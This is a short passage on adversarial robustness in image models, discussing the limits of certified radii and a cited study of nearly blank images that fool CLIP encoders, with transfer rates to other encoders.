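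Harmless changes can be just as large. Photographing a sign from a slightly different angle may alter nearly every pixel value without changing what the sign means. If someone repaints a "20" as an "80", the correct label changes, but a classifier with a large enough certified radius would be guaranteed to keep the old one. This problem limits how large a radius a client should want, though a radius of 0.171 is far too small for it to matter.

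*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes attacks that use almost empty images, rather than altered photographs, which an encoder matches to a concept of the attacker's choice. Images made for one CLIP encoder succeeded 93.9% of the time on that encoder, but only 0.6% on DINOv3 and 1.1% on another version of CLIP. A second encoder would therefore help much more here than against attacks on FARE and its relatives. But if every client of a service uses the same encoder, the attacker needs to fool only that one. A certificate would not help, because there is no original image for the attacker to stay close to.
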